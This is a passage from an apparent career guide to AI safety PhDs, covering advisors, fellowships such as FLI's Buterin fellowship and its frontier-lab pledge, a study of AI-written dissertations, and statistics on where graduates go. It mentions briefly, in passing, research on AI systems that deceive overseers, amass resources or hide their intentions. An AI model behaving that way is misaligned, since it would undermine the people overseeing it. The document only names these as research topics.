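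Hadfield-Menell's interest form helps outsiders a little, because everyone answers the same questions and nobody gains by knowing how to write an appealing email. McAuley's exception for people who have worked with a collaborator puts outsiders at a disadvantage, although an advisor would understandably want to know about that work.

Short programmes can introduce outsiders to professors. Maksym Andriushchenko, who leads an AI safety and alignment group in Tübingen, Germany, also mentors MATS fellows, with one to two hours of individual meetings a week, according to MATS's *Maksym Andriushchenko*. After a few months, an advisor knows far more about someone than an application would show. A nine-week fellowship in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had mentors from Harvard, MIT and Northeastern in summer 2026, and provided a $10,000 stipend and free housing for people from elsewhere. *LASR Labs Winter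 2027 applications are open* reports that some alumni of LASR, a London programme, now do safety research in PhD programmes.

Some of these opportunities have entry requirements that recreate the problem. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, asked applicants for its summer 2026 internship to have co-authored a paper at a top conference, according to *Research Engineer Intern (Summer 2026)*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that OpenAI's safety fellowship requires letters of reference. The Massachusetts fellowship doesn't sponsor visas, so it is open only to people who can already work in the United States, according to *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*. CHAI's willingness to take foreigners, remote workers and people with no research experience is therefore very useful to someone starting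 with no contacts, though it still asks for grades and programming ability and accepts few applicants.

### Admissions in 2025 and 2026

American visa policy has made admission riskier for foreign applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 55% of those who earned US doctorates in AI software fields in 2024 were not US residents. It forecasts that their number will fall because the federal government has been revoking student visas and discouraging foreign students from enrolling. In 2024 a reader of the essay on applying could still recommend graduate school as one of the easiest routes to long-term permission to work in the United States. That argument is weaker now, so a foreign applicant would be wise to apply in at least two countries. Creager accepts international students in Canada, and ISTA teaches its doctoral programme in English.

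Competition has probably increased as well. About 95,000 people earned American master's degrees in AI software fields in 2024, up 82% in two years, while about 6,000 earned doctorates. Many master's graduates never apply for a PhD, but the pool of qualified applicants has grown much faster than the number of students any professor can supervise. The pressure may ease in the longer run, since the number of undergraduates majoring in computer science at four-year universities fell 11% between 2024 and 2025.

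Admissions figures are scarce. One reader of the application essay put the acceptance rate at British centres for doctoral training in AI at about 10%, while MATS had places for about 5% of its applicants in summer 2026. The number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, but most of those graduates started before 2020, so the rise doesn't show whether universities have cut their intakes recently. A cut in 2025 would not show up until about 2030. Until then, the best evidence for an applicant is what each advisor says about places for next year, and advisors often say they have one or none.

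### One advisor or two

Twelve of the twenty doctoral students at CHAI name an advisor in their entries. Five of the twelve have two advisors, Russell and someone who works in a neighbouring field. Niklas Lauffer's second advisor is Sanjit Seshia, and Lauffer uses formal methods (mathematical proofs about how a system behaves). Mark Bedaywi works with Nika Haghtalab on the economic side of computer science.

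Two advisors can together cover a topic that neither knows completely, and the student still has a supervisor if one becomes unavailable. But it is harder to schedule meetings with both, and they may want the student to write different papers. A student should find out early which advisor provides the funding and which makes the final decisions about the thesis.

Eleven of the twelve students name Russell as an advisor, and CHAI lists five postdocs who also work with him. Meeting each of these sixteen people for an hour a week would take two full working days. In a group of that size, postdocs and senior students have to do much of the daily supervision, so they matter almost as much to a newcomer as the professor does.

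### How students get a topic

A student's first project commonly comes from the advisor or a senior student, because a newcomer doesn't yet know which ideas people have tried. Later, students are expected to find their own. The advisor's grants limit which projects they can choose. These limits are narrow in a British studentship with a named project and wider for a student with their own fellowship. Karim Abdel Sadek, for example, studies cooperation between AI systems at Berkeley, funded by a fellowship in that field. At Waterloo, Creager's students have their own projects and also join collaborations inside and outside the lab.

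Most professors will accept a safety topic if it can produce papers that their own field respects. This is usually a reasonable compromise, but the research question can change. A student who begins by asking whether a model hides its intentions may finish with a slightly better score on a standard test of honesty, because reviewers know how to assess that. An advisor who cares about safety will notice this shift.

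### Computing power and models

A student's research options depend on which models they can access. Students can inspect, alter and retrain a model with public weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) on the university's own machines, which makes it suitable for interpretability research. With a commercial model, outsiders can usually only send text and read the answers, which is enough to test how the model behaves but not to find out why. Even the fellows in OpenAI's programme have only this kind of access.

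Students can look for computing power outside the department. The Center for AI Safety has a cluster for academics anywhere in the world who work on AI safety, and the Massachusetts fellowship offered up to $10,000 in computing support. Neither replaces steady access. A student needs to know before accepting an offer what computing power they can use in an ordinary week, because waiting for a machine delays feedback from experiments.

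### Summers at companies and leave at nonprofits

Many doctoral students in machine learning spend a summer or two at a company. Krueger interned on Google DeepMind's safety team in 2018, while training in Montreal. Erdem Biyik, later a CHAI postdoc, interned at Google for part of 2021, where he adapted a method from his Stanford doctoral research for recommender systems. Frontier labs attract safety students because interns can work with large models and see which problems worry the people who build them. Interns may also leave with a reference or a job offer.

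An internship at a company takes a student away from the thesis for a summer, often to work on a project that the company chose. Companies can also delay or forbid publication, so a student should get the rules in writing before starting work that is meant to become a chapter. Foreign students in the United States need work authorization linked to their studies, and the university has to help them get it.

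Students can also intern at an academic safety group when their own university has none. Dillon Sandhu came to CHAI from a PhD at Duke, and Mohamad Danesh from one at McGill. Alex Turner interned at CHAI while a doctoral student at Oregon State, returned as a research fellow and then joined Google DeepMind.

Taking leave to work at a nonprofit is a bigger step, because the job may have no end date. Lawrence Chan went to METR while still a Berkeley student, and had earlier been at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. If AI progress is as fast as some forecasters expect, more students will want to take such leave. Whether they can return depends on the university's rules, the advisor's patience and grant funding. Leave tends to turn into dropping out unless the student agrees on a return date and on what would count as a finished thesis.

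### Questions for an advisor

An applicant with an offer is in a strong position to ask direct questions, and most advisors will respect them for it. These are worth asking:

- How often does the advisor meet each student alone, and who else reads their drafts?
- Which safety problem does the advisor think people are neglecting, and which popular one is a waste of time?
- Who pays in each year, and which of those grants restrict the topic?
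- How many students have left without finishing in the last five years, and why?
- What computing power can a student use without asking permission?
- Have students spent summers at frontier labs or taken leave at nonprofits, and did they come back?
- Does the advisor work for a company now, or plan to? If the advisor goes on leave, who will supervise the student, sign the forms and pay the stipend?
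- What may students use AI for when they write papers and the thesis?

The question about leave is realistic because professors do go to companies, some of them permanently. Pieter Abbeel has been a Berkeley professor since 2008 and was also a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017. His student Hadfield-Menell had two other advisors, Anca Dragan and Russell, a protection that a student with one advisor lacks. The best answer an advisor can give is the name of a colleague who has already agreed to step in. "We would work something out" is a poor answer, even when the advisor means it.

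### When supervision goes wrong

The most common failure in supervision is probably neglect. It starts with cancelled meetings and drafts that come back after a month with two comments. Older students in the group will know whether this is normal, so a new student can ask when each of them last had an hour alone with the advisor. Regular meetings don't help much, though, if the advisor doesn't know the student's topic well enough to tell a good idea from a bad one.

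Some advisors use students as staff. Helping with other people's projects is a sensible way to spend a first semester, but a student should have led a project by the end of the second year. It is a warning sign if a group's students are always middle authors on its papers.

A student can also drift out of safety research without any conflict with their advisor. If the grant is for robotics, for example, even a kind and attentive advisor may steer each safety idea a little closer to robotics. Applicants can check for this by reading the theses of the advisor's earlier students who arrived with an interest in safety. If none of them wrote about safety, the next student probably won't either.

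Conflicts over a student's departure tend to surface late, when the student has a job offer and the advisor has a grant report to write. An advisor who speaks bitterly about former students who went to companies is likely to resent the next student who does.

Problems with an advisor are much easier to fix early than late. Berkeley gives students two semesters to find a permanent advisor, so they can test a working relationship before relying on it. A second advisor can help a student whose first advisor is bad. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* also suggests spending time at another university's lab or at a safety hub in Berkeley, Boston or London. That can relieve loneliness and provide better criticism, though the student's home advisor still controls the funding and the degree.

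### AI-written dissertations

A newer worry about supervision is that students may give AI the work meant to train them. *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) measures how common this is in American science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The researchers collected the dissertations of about 226,000 people who graduated between 2019 and May 2026, nearly all the graduates in most of these fields. They used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check every abstract for AI-written text. They also ran it on a sample of complete dissertations and found that an AI-written abstract is a good sign of AI writing in the rest.

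AI writing appeared in no dissertations before 2023 and in 29% of them in 2026. The share rose from 1.7% in 2023 to 18.8% in 2025, according to *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report on the paper. Mathematics and computer science had the highest share, 36%. Pangram classified nine in ten of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-written, so most of these students did more than ask for help with a few sentences.

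Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclose any use of AI. Universities have given students little guidance, and the researchers found few with policies that explicitly cover dissertation research. In their own paper, the researchers state that Claude Fable 5.1 drafted parts of the text, which they then heavily revised.

Gross and colleagues value writing because it forces researchers to state ideas precisely, which is often when they find a mistake in the logic or method. This is a good reason for concern, but the detector can't show whether any particular student skipped that thinking. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026) also points out that the figures don't show how students used the AI. One student might have written every argument in rough English and asked for a clean version, while another might have asked a model what the results meant.

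The researchers also used LinkedIn profiles to see where graduates went to work. Among those who had been undergraduates in the United States, people with AI-written abstracts were 17% less likely to go into academia and 16% more likely to go into industry. For example, if 40 of every 100 other graduates took academic jobs, about 33 of every 100 with AI-written abstracts would. The link was weaker among people who had been undergraduates abroad.

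This doesn't show that using AI pushes people out of academia. Comparing graduates of the same programme in the same year removes differences between universities and job markets, but not differences in what the students wanted. Gross suggests that those who already planned to leave academia may have been readier to let AI write the dissertation, since they didn't expect future employers to judge them by it. The weaker link among foreign students fits this explanation, because many of them may use AI for help with English, whatever career they want. A weak or absent advisor could also lead to both AI use and leaving academia, because the student would lack help with the dissertation and a strong letter for an academic job.

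AI writing was rare until 2025, so most of the graduates who used it had been out of university for little more than a year when the researchers checked their careers. Some may still return to academia, and others may leave it.

Gross and colleagues treat careers as a possible proxy for how well students were trained. This proxy works badly in AI safety, where a graduate who joins a frontier lab's safety team may be the best-trained person in the group. Graduates' ability to find mistakes in their own work matters more, and an advisor can test it by asking a student to defend a draft aloud without using AI.

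## Fellowships that pay for AI safety PhDs

A dedicated fellowship pays for a PhD on condition that the student works on AI safety or a named part of it. The student's income then doesn't depend on the advisor's grants. Most doctoral students at Berkeley live on their advisors' grants after the first year, but a fellow there can work on a question those grants don't cover and doesn't have to change topic when a grant runs out. A fellowship can also help with admission, because an advisor who can't afford another student may still take one who brings funding.

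A student with a fellowship still needs an advisor who will supervise the topic, and must still meet the department's course and teaching requirements. The funder also has its own idea of what counts as safety research, so the student swaps the restrictions on the advisor's grants for those of a funder they chose. That is a good trade for someone who already knows what they want to study. It matters less to a newcomer with no ideas yet, who would probably have started on one of the advisor's projects anyway.

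### The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has run fellowships since 2021. The main one for doctoral students is named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. According to FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, fellows get five years of tuition and fees, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses such as travel and computing. The $10,000 is also yearly, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), so a full fellowship is worth about $250,000 plus tuition. Five years is slightly less than Berkeley's target of five and a half for a PhD, but FLI can extend the funding.

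The FLI stipend may not leave a student better off. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* describes it as matching the stipend of the student's own programme, up to $40,000. On that reading, a student whose department pays $36,000 would get the same amount from FLI instead. In autumn 2023, mmfli told applicants in *AI Existential Safety Fellowships* that FLI adjusts the amount to local conditions in other countries.

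The fellowship is for people who plan to do a PhD on existential safety, and for current doctoral students who would otherwise have no funding for such work. *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI* gives the detailed rules for one round. FLI pays only once a university has admitted the student. The advisor must confirm that they will support research on existential safety, which gives them something close to a veto even though the student doesn't depend on their budget. If a student has two advisors, both must confirm. First-year students who haven't settled on an advisor need only show that one suitable professor would agree. A student who changes advisors needs a new confirmation. Every fellow also sends FLI a progress report of about a page by 1 July each year.

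The last deadline was 21 November 2025, shortly before most American PhD deadlines, so people applied for the fellowship and the degree at about the same time. FLI refunded short-listed applicants' application fees for up to five PhD programmes, or $400 at $80 each.

### What FLI counts as existential safety

FLI defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, for example by causing human extinction. It funds analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe and what research would make one less likely. It also funds technical work that could, if successful, help reduce the risk to extremely low levels.

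FLI's list of eligible research includes giving AI systems objectives that don't reward dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving overseers or amassing resources, so CHAI's off-switch game would fit easily. Interpretability counts to the extent that it helps predict whether a system could cause a catastrophe in new kinds of situations. Protecting advanced AI from cyberattacks also counts.

FLI's fellowship does not automatically cover work on preventing collisions between self-driving cars, or on stopping racial discrimination by systems that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. FLI calls such work valuable but outside the fellowship's scope. It also excludes research that only makes AI more capable, such as work on better generative models.

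FLI makes an exception for work on any of these subjects that is part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. This is sensible, since a method developed for cars might well matter for more dangerous systems. But it means the same experiment can qualify or not depending on the student's argument for it, and a one-page annual report gives FLI little chance to check whether the student still believes that argument.

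### The fellows

By October 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed 17 PhD fellows: eight in the class of 2022, two in each of the next three classes, and three in the class of 2026. Six are at Berkeley, three at Oxford and two at Stanford, and no other university has more than one. The class sizes are slightly uncertain because in August FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships* had 15 names and put Yawen Duan at Cambridge in the class of 2023, while the newer list puts Duan at Oxford in the class of 2026.

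At least three fellows, Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, had been CHAI interns. Someone who helped FLI review PhD applications wrote in *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute* that most applications were outstanding and that most came from a handful of universities. The reviewer concluded that FLI could fund more students without lowering its standards. The concentration of applications in a few universities also suggests that the fellowship mainly reaches people who already know the right professors.

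### The pledge about frontier labs

FLI wants its fellows to have no financial conflicts of interest. It thinks that fellows moving to companies that are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) or superintelligence, and that aren't pushing for strong, binding regulation, is bad for humanity on balance. It thinks so even when they join a safety team, which many in the field would dispute.

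Fellows must confirm that they know of this assessment and agree to a pledge, which names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A fellow who takes a job at such a company within two years of completing the fellowship will donate half of their gross pay each month, including half of any bonuses or stock options. The money goes to a charity that both the fellow and FLI accept.

To see what this could cost, take the $3,850 a week that Anthropic pays participants in its four-month fellows programme, a figure from the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. That is a training stipend, and permanent research staff probably earn more. Over a full year it would come to:

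52 × $3,850 = $200,200

The fellow would donate $100,100 and keep the same amount before tax, which is two and a half times the FLI stipend. Because the pledge is for half of gross pay, take-home pay depends heavily on whether the donation is tax-deductible. At a hypothetical tax rate of 30%, the fellow would keep about $70,000 if the whole donation is deductible and about $40,000 if none of it is.

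The pledge has no clear end date. If the donations stop two years after the fellowship, someone who went straight to a lab would give a total of $200,200. If they continue for as long as the person holds the job, the total would pass the fellowship's value without tuition, $250,000, after two and a half years.

Other details are also unclear. Employees of private companies often can't sell their shares when they receive them, which makes it hard to donate half of them each month. A student who leaves the PhD after three years to join a lab may or may not have "completed" the fellowship, and such departures could become common with AI advancing this fast. It is also unclear how the terms apply to summer internships during the degree. Anyone who receives such an offer would benefit from getting FLI's answers in writing before accepting.

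The pledge's wording allows a fellow to spend two years at a nonprofit such as METR and then join Anthropic without donating anything. The pledge probably has its largest effect on who applies, because students who hope to work at a frontier lab have a good reason not to. If few future fellows join these companies, that would therefore be weak evidence that the pledge had changed anyone's plans.

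FLI probably added the pledge after the 2023 round, and it was in place by August 2026. FLI doesn't say when it introduced the pledge, but Chen and Jin, two fellows who advertised the fellowship in autumn 2022, don't mention it, and neither do the two announcements from 2023. It would be strange to leave out a term that could cost someone $100,000 a year, though announcements can be incomplete.

The wording is for people who are accepting a fellowship, so the twelve fellows in the classes of 2022 to 2024 probably never agreed to donate. At most, the five fellows in the classes of 2025 and 2026 did. A five-year PhD that began in 2025 ends around 2030, so probably no one has had to donate yet.

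The same pledge applies to FLI's postdoctoral fellowship, which pays $80,000 a year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*. All four postdoctoral fellows are from the classes of 2022 to 2024, so they too probably received their grants before the pledge existed.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships*, the institute is not accepting applications in autumn 2026 for any of its three fellowships while it reassesses the programme's direction. It gives no date for a decision. People who hope to start a PhD in autumn 2027 will need another source of funding.

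### Other schemes for doctoral students

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, supports doctoral research on problems that involve several AI systems or several people, such as negotiation and collusion. Applications for its *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* close on 20 December 2026. The charity generally doesn't fund work on aligning one AI system with one person, so the off-switch game, which fits FLI's definition well, would probably fall outside its scope. The foundation lets fellows change their plans as long as they stay within cooperative AI.

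The Cooperative AI Foundation's PhD fellowship has become less generous. In the first round, the foundation offered to raise each fellow's income to $40,000 a year and to pay tuition where necessary. According to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, it chose 14 fellows from 240 applicants in the second round, and only those ranked in the top 1%, presumably two or three people, got money for living expenses. *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)*, an AI-written listing, adds that tuition was no longer covered. The 2027 call offers budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing, but doesn't mention living expenses. Most of these fellows will still depend on an advisor's grants or on other awards. Annie Ulichney, one of the 2026 fellows, has a research fellowship from the US National Science Foundation that isn't tied to safety.

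The Future of Life Institute's second doctoral scheme, the *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, supports research on how the United States and China could reduce the risks of competing over AI. A fellow might study whether arms control can work when military AI looks the same as civilian AI. The scheme offers the same money as the Buterin fellowship but doesn't include the pledge about frontier labs. The institute lists five fellows, in Britain, Denmark and the United States.

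In Britain, the most relevant public money goes through centres for doctoral training. The University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* describes a programme devoted entirely to AI safety, defined mainly as showing that increasingly autonomous systems remain safe as they and their surroundings change. The programme admits lawyers, philosophers and sociologists as well as computer scientists. Much of its work would not meet FLI's definition.

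York's admissions process is unusually open to outsiders, because applicants need neither a supervisor nor a research proposal at the first stage, and staff read the applications without names. Those who pass attend a group discussion and an interview in York. The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* lists a stipend of £20,780 plus fees. That is below UKRI's minimum for 2026–27, so it is probably a year old. The competition for 2027–28 was due to open in November or December 2026. Some places are closed to foreign applicants, so each advertisement is worth checking. The University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), for example, was open only to applicants who qualify for home fees.

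The company schemes that ran in 2026 don't pay for a PhD. Anthropic's fellows get a weekly stipend and about $15,000 a month for computing. Applications for OpenAI's safety fellowship closed on 3 May, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*.

OpenAI came closer to paying for doctoral study in 2023. *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced a $10 million programme with Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Graduate students could apply for $150,000 for one year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. They needed no experience in alignment. OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to students so that they, not their university, would decide how to use it. In return, students had to send a short email every quarter and make their results public. OpenAI hoped to continue the programme if it went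 well. It later dissolved its superalignment team, according to a *New Yorker* investigation that The Next Web describes. A student who changes topic for a one-year grant risks the funder changing its plans before the PhD is finished.

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, used to offer almost the same package as FLI. Bergal's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) advertised up to five years of tuition and fees, with $40,000 a year to live on and $10,000 for research. The fellowship had no fixed definition of safety research. Fellows had to be interested in the long-term, large-scale effects of AI and could decide for themselves which research would help most. In 2021 the foundation chose four people from 397 applicants, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021).

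The classes of 2019 to 2022 had 33 fellows and cost about $7.5 million. The 2022 class cost about $167,000 per fellow, compared with $256,000 for the previous three classes. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) suggests two reasons: FLI paid half the cost of five of the eleven fellows, and some of the others had already done much of their PhD. Adam Gleave, for instance, was a fifth-year student. The 2022 class is the last one that *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists.

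This is how the schemes compare in December 2026. A dash means that the funder gives no figure.

| Scheme | Money | Length | Fellows | Main conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, Buterin PhD Fellowship | Tuition, $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research a year | 5 years, extendable | 17 | Existential safety; advisor's confirmation; pledge about frontier labs | Paused |
| FLI, US-China AI Governance | Same as above | 5 years, extendable | 5 | Reducing risk in US-China relations on AI | Paused |
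| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | Research budgets; in 2026, up to $40,000 a year for the top-ranked | Up to 3 years for living expenses | 14 in 2026 | Problems with several agents | Open until 20 December |
| York, SAINTS | Fees and £20,780 a year | 3–4 years is normal in Britain | – | Safety of AI systems; some places for home students only | New round due November or December |
| Anthropic fellows | $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing | 4 months | Over 200 | Full-time research; doesn't pay for a PhD | Recruiting |
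| OpenAI safety fellowship | Stipend and computing | About 5 months | – | A paper, benchmark or dataset; doesn't pay for a PhD | Under way; applications closed |
| Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship | Tuition, $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research a year | Up to 5 years | 33 in 2019–2022 | Interest in the long-term effects of AI | No class listed since 2022 |
| OpenAI graduate grants | $75,000 stipend and $75,000 for computing and research | 1 year | – | Public results; quarterly email | Closed in February 2024 |

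None of these funders currently offers new applicants the full cost of an American PhD. Someone starting one in 2027 will most likely rely on departmental support, an advisor's grants or a general fellowship.

### Did the money change anything?

A fellowship should be judged by comparing what its students do with what they would have done without it. If they would have written the same papers with someone else's money, the fellowship has achieved very little. People usually look only at what fellows achieve, as FLI's page does by listing their papers.

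The six FLI fellows at Berkeley would probably have done a PhD without the fellowship, because their departments would normally have supported them. The fellowship could still have changed their topic or freed them from working on somebody else's project. In the earlier worked illustration, this would raise a, the amount of safety research a student does each year during the degree. If a fellowship raises a from 0.6 to 0.9, it adds 1.5 years' worth of research over five years. Each added year costs about $167,000 before tuition, which is expensive but not absurd. The gain could be close to zero if the student already had a safety advisor with flexible grants.

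A foreign student with a PhD offer from a British university but no studentship may be unable to accept the offer without the fellowship, so the fellowship could be the reason the student does a PhD there.

The class of 2022 shows how hard it is to work out how much credit a funder deserves. Open Philanthropy and FLI split the cost of funding Chen, Jenner, Treutlein, Usman Anwar and Zhijing Jin equally. If either had dropped out, the other might well have paid in full. Both can count all five as successes, so adding their totals together would count each person twice. Several were also already committed to safety, including Jenner, the former CHAI intern, and Anwar, a student of David Krueger.

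A grant can do some good even when its fellow would have had funding anyway. If FLI pays for a student whom the advisor would otherwise have supported, the advisor can spend the money saved on somebody else. This may produce one more safety researcher if the advisor runs a safety group, but in a robotics group it will probably produce another roboticist.

Funders have handled this problem in different ways. FLI asked current doctoral students to explain how the money would let them continue research on existential safety or switch to it, but its announcement didn't ask this of people who hadn't started a PhD. Open Philanthropy welcomed students who already had funding, because it also wanted to build a community. That may have been worthwhile, but the number of PhDs funded doesn't measure that benefit. The Cooperative AI Foundation's original top-ups avoided paying twice for the same living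 costs. OpenAI looked for people new to alignment, because a grant was more likely to change what they worked on, though perhaps they were also more likely to return to other work when it ended.

Selecting by track record makes the difficulty worse, because applicants with the best papers and references are the safest choice but also the most likely to have other offers. A funder that wants to change what people do should look more closely at good applicants who could not otherwise do the work, even if its list of fellows is less impressive.

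The best available way to check whether a fellowship changes careers is to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out. In an invented example, 80% of fellows and 60% of runners-up work on safety three years after the PhD, which would mean that the fellowship changed the careers of about 20 in every 100 fellows. At $250,000 per fellow, each changed career would cost $1.25 million, five times the figure obtained by simply counting fellows. With 17 people in each group, the comparison would be about 14 against 10, which could easily be due to chance, so funders would have to pool their records to learn much.

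FLI knows which applicants it short-listed and then rejected, and it could write to them during the pause to ask what they did instead. Asking applicants in advance what they would do if rejected is easier but less reliable, because they can guess which answer would help their chances.

A student can apply the test by comparing the offers they have with and without the fellowship. A student with no other funding has a lot to gain, but one who already has a fully funded place in a safety group, and who might want to work at a frontier lab straight after the PhD, could lose money by accepting FLI's terms.

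## Counting where graduates go

No published survey appears to follow the graduates of academic safety groups. Anyone tracking them has to count by hand, mostly from the lists of former students on the groups' websites. Surveys of all new computing PhDs help to interpret such a count, because a large share of AI graduates go to companies whatever they studied.

Two large surveys cover new computing PhDs in the United States. NCSES surveys the graduates, and more than 90% of them reply, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). But its job figures for computer science don't show AI separately. The Computing Research Association, to which many North American computing departments belong, surveys the departments instead, in its yearly Taulbee Survey. The 2024 edition has separate figures for AI and machine learning, which makes it the best benchmark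 available, even though only half of the departments answered.

### New AI PhDs in the United States and Canada

Siek and Batten (2025), in *Taulbee Survey 2024*, counted 545 people who earned PhDs in AI or machine learning between July 2023 and June 2024, and placed 463 of them in the United States or Canada. Stanford HAI uses the survey in its AI Index to follow three sectors in those two countries:

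| Year of PhD | Industry | Academia | Government | Total | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 388 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65% |

Stanford HAI gives two figures for industry's share of new AI PhDs in 2024, 65% in the text and 62.75% in a chart. Both are correct, but they have different denominators. The 65% is 288 out of the 442 people in the table. The 62.75% is 288 out of 459, which adds eight graduates who were self-employed, five who were unemployed and four with some other status. Neither figure includes another four graduates whose jobs the departments didn't know. The lower figure better describes what happens to new AI PhDs because it includes those who are unemployed.

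Since 2022, the number of graduates going to industry has stayed nearly flat, while industry's share has fallen by 12 percentage points. In the highlights of the same report, Stanford HAI mistakenly says that the share stayed flat and that all the growth went to academia. Of the 80 extra graduates in 2024, 66 went to academia, eight to industry and six to government. Industry's share had risen from 49% in 2010 to 77% in 2022, but by 2024 it was back to its 2017 level.

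Even these figures are less reliable than they look. In 2022, 182 departments replied to the survey, but only 157 did in 2024, so part of any change may come from which departments dropped out. This affects shares less than raw numbers. Departments also reported 545 other graduates (the same number, by coincidence) without giving a specialty. Some of them must have worked on AI, and departments didn't know where 406 of the 545 had gone.

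The departments had also lost track of 48 of the 545 graduates known to be in AI. Counting jobs anywhere in the world, 308 of the 545 went to industry. Industry's share is therefore between 57%, if none of the missing 48 went there, and 65%, if all of them did. That range is tolerable, but if a safety group lost track of even three or four of its 15 graduates, the range would be too wide, at 20 percentage points or more.

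### How many of the academic jobs are postdocs

Of the 145 AI graduates who went to universities, 62 became postdocs and 38 got tenure-track posts, which are professorships that can become permanent. Another 21 were research staff and 15 were teachers. The remaining nine were in other computing departments, where the survey doesn't distinguish between kinds of job.

About 32% of graduates with a known outcome went into academia, but 8% went straight into a tenure-track post. The 8% is the more relevant figure for a funder who wants more people to supervise doctoral students. The AI Index doesn't show how many of the 66 extra academic jobs were postdocs. If most were, the move towards academia could partly reverse within a few years, when those contracts end.

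The federal survey gives a rough check on the 8%. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*, 56.1% of the men who earned computer science doctorates in 2024 had a definite job other than a postdoc. Of those jobs, 24.8% were academic, and 60% of the academic ones were tenure-track:

0.561 × 0.248 × 0.60 = 0.083

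That figure is also 8%, although it covers only men, across all of computer science. The agreement is reassuring because the two surveys had different respondents.

The surveys differ on how many graduates are still looking for a position. In the federal survey, 20.7% of these men were seeking work or further study, while Siek and Batten found only five unemployed people among the 463 AI graduates in the Taulbee Survey. This is probably because graduates answer the federal survey around the time they finish, whereas departments answered the Taulbee Survey between October 2024 and March 2025, when most graduates had found something. A count made at graduation would therefore miss about a fifth of destinations.

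Of the 288 industry jobs, 213 were in research and 59 were not. The survey doesn't name employers, so we can't use it to count how many of these people went to frontier labs, or to test the common complaint that the labs take most of the best graduates. No benchmark exists for the number who go to frontier labs.

### The 2025 survey

A newer edition, the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, covers people who graduated in 2024–25, but only for computing as a whole. Of the 1,515 US graduates with a known outcome, 935 (61.7%) went to industry and 488 went to academia. Departments didn't know what had happened to another 578.

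The association also follows 63 departments that have answered every year since 2020, which removes the problem of departments dropping out. In these departments, industry took 63.1% of the 2022 graduates but only 54.8% of the 2024 ones, with 2023 in between at 60.0%. By 2025 its share was back up to 61.4%. Academia's share fell from 40.1% to 33.1% in 2025.

The AI Index describes the growth of academia as the reversal of a decade-long trend. For computing as a whole, most of that reversal was gone a year later. AI is the largest specialty in the survey, so its figures have probably moved the same way, but nobody can confirm this from the published report. The Computing Research Association's *Appendix* explains that the old table of jobs by specialty has been split into separate figures for jobs and specialties, so 2024 is the last year with an AI benchmark.

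The number of graduates will probably fall in a few years. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that 15% fewer people started computer science doctorates in 2025 than in 2024 in the departments the association follows. Around 2030, a safety group could therefore send fewer people to every kind of employer even if no one's preferences have changed.

### Fifteen former students at CHAI

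CHAI, the Berkeley centre, is a good group to start with because it has existed since 2016 and its alumni list gives a current job for every former doctoral student. Of the 22 people on the list, 15 were doctoral students. The others were staff, postdocs, research fellows and an undergraduate.

| Destination | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 5 | Michael Dennis and Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta) |
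| Nonprofit | 5 | Vael Gates and Adam Gleave (FAR.AI), Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) |
| University, faculty post | 3 | Jaime Fernandez Fisac (Princeton), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) |
| Other company | 2 | Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise) |
| Government | 0 | – |

A third of the former students are at frontier labs. But with so few people, chance alone could have produced a very different result. A standard way to show this is the 95% Wilson interval, which gives the range of underlying probabilities that fit the observed share reasonably well. For a share p among n people, with z = 1.96, its ends are:

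[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

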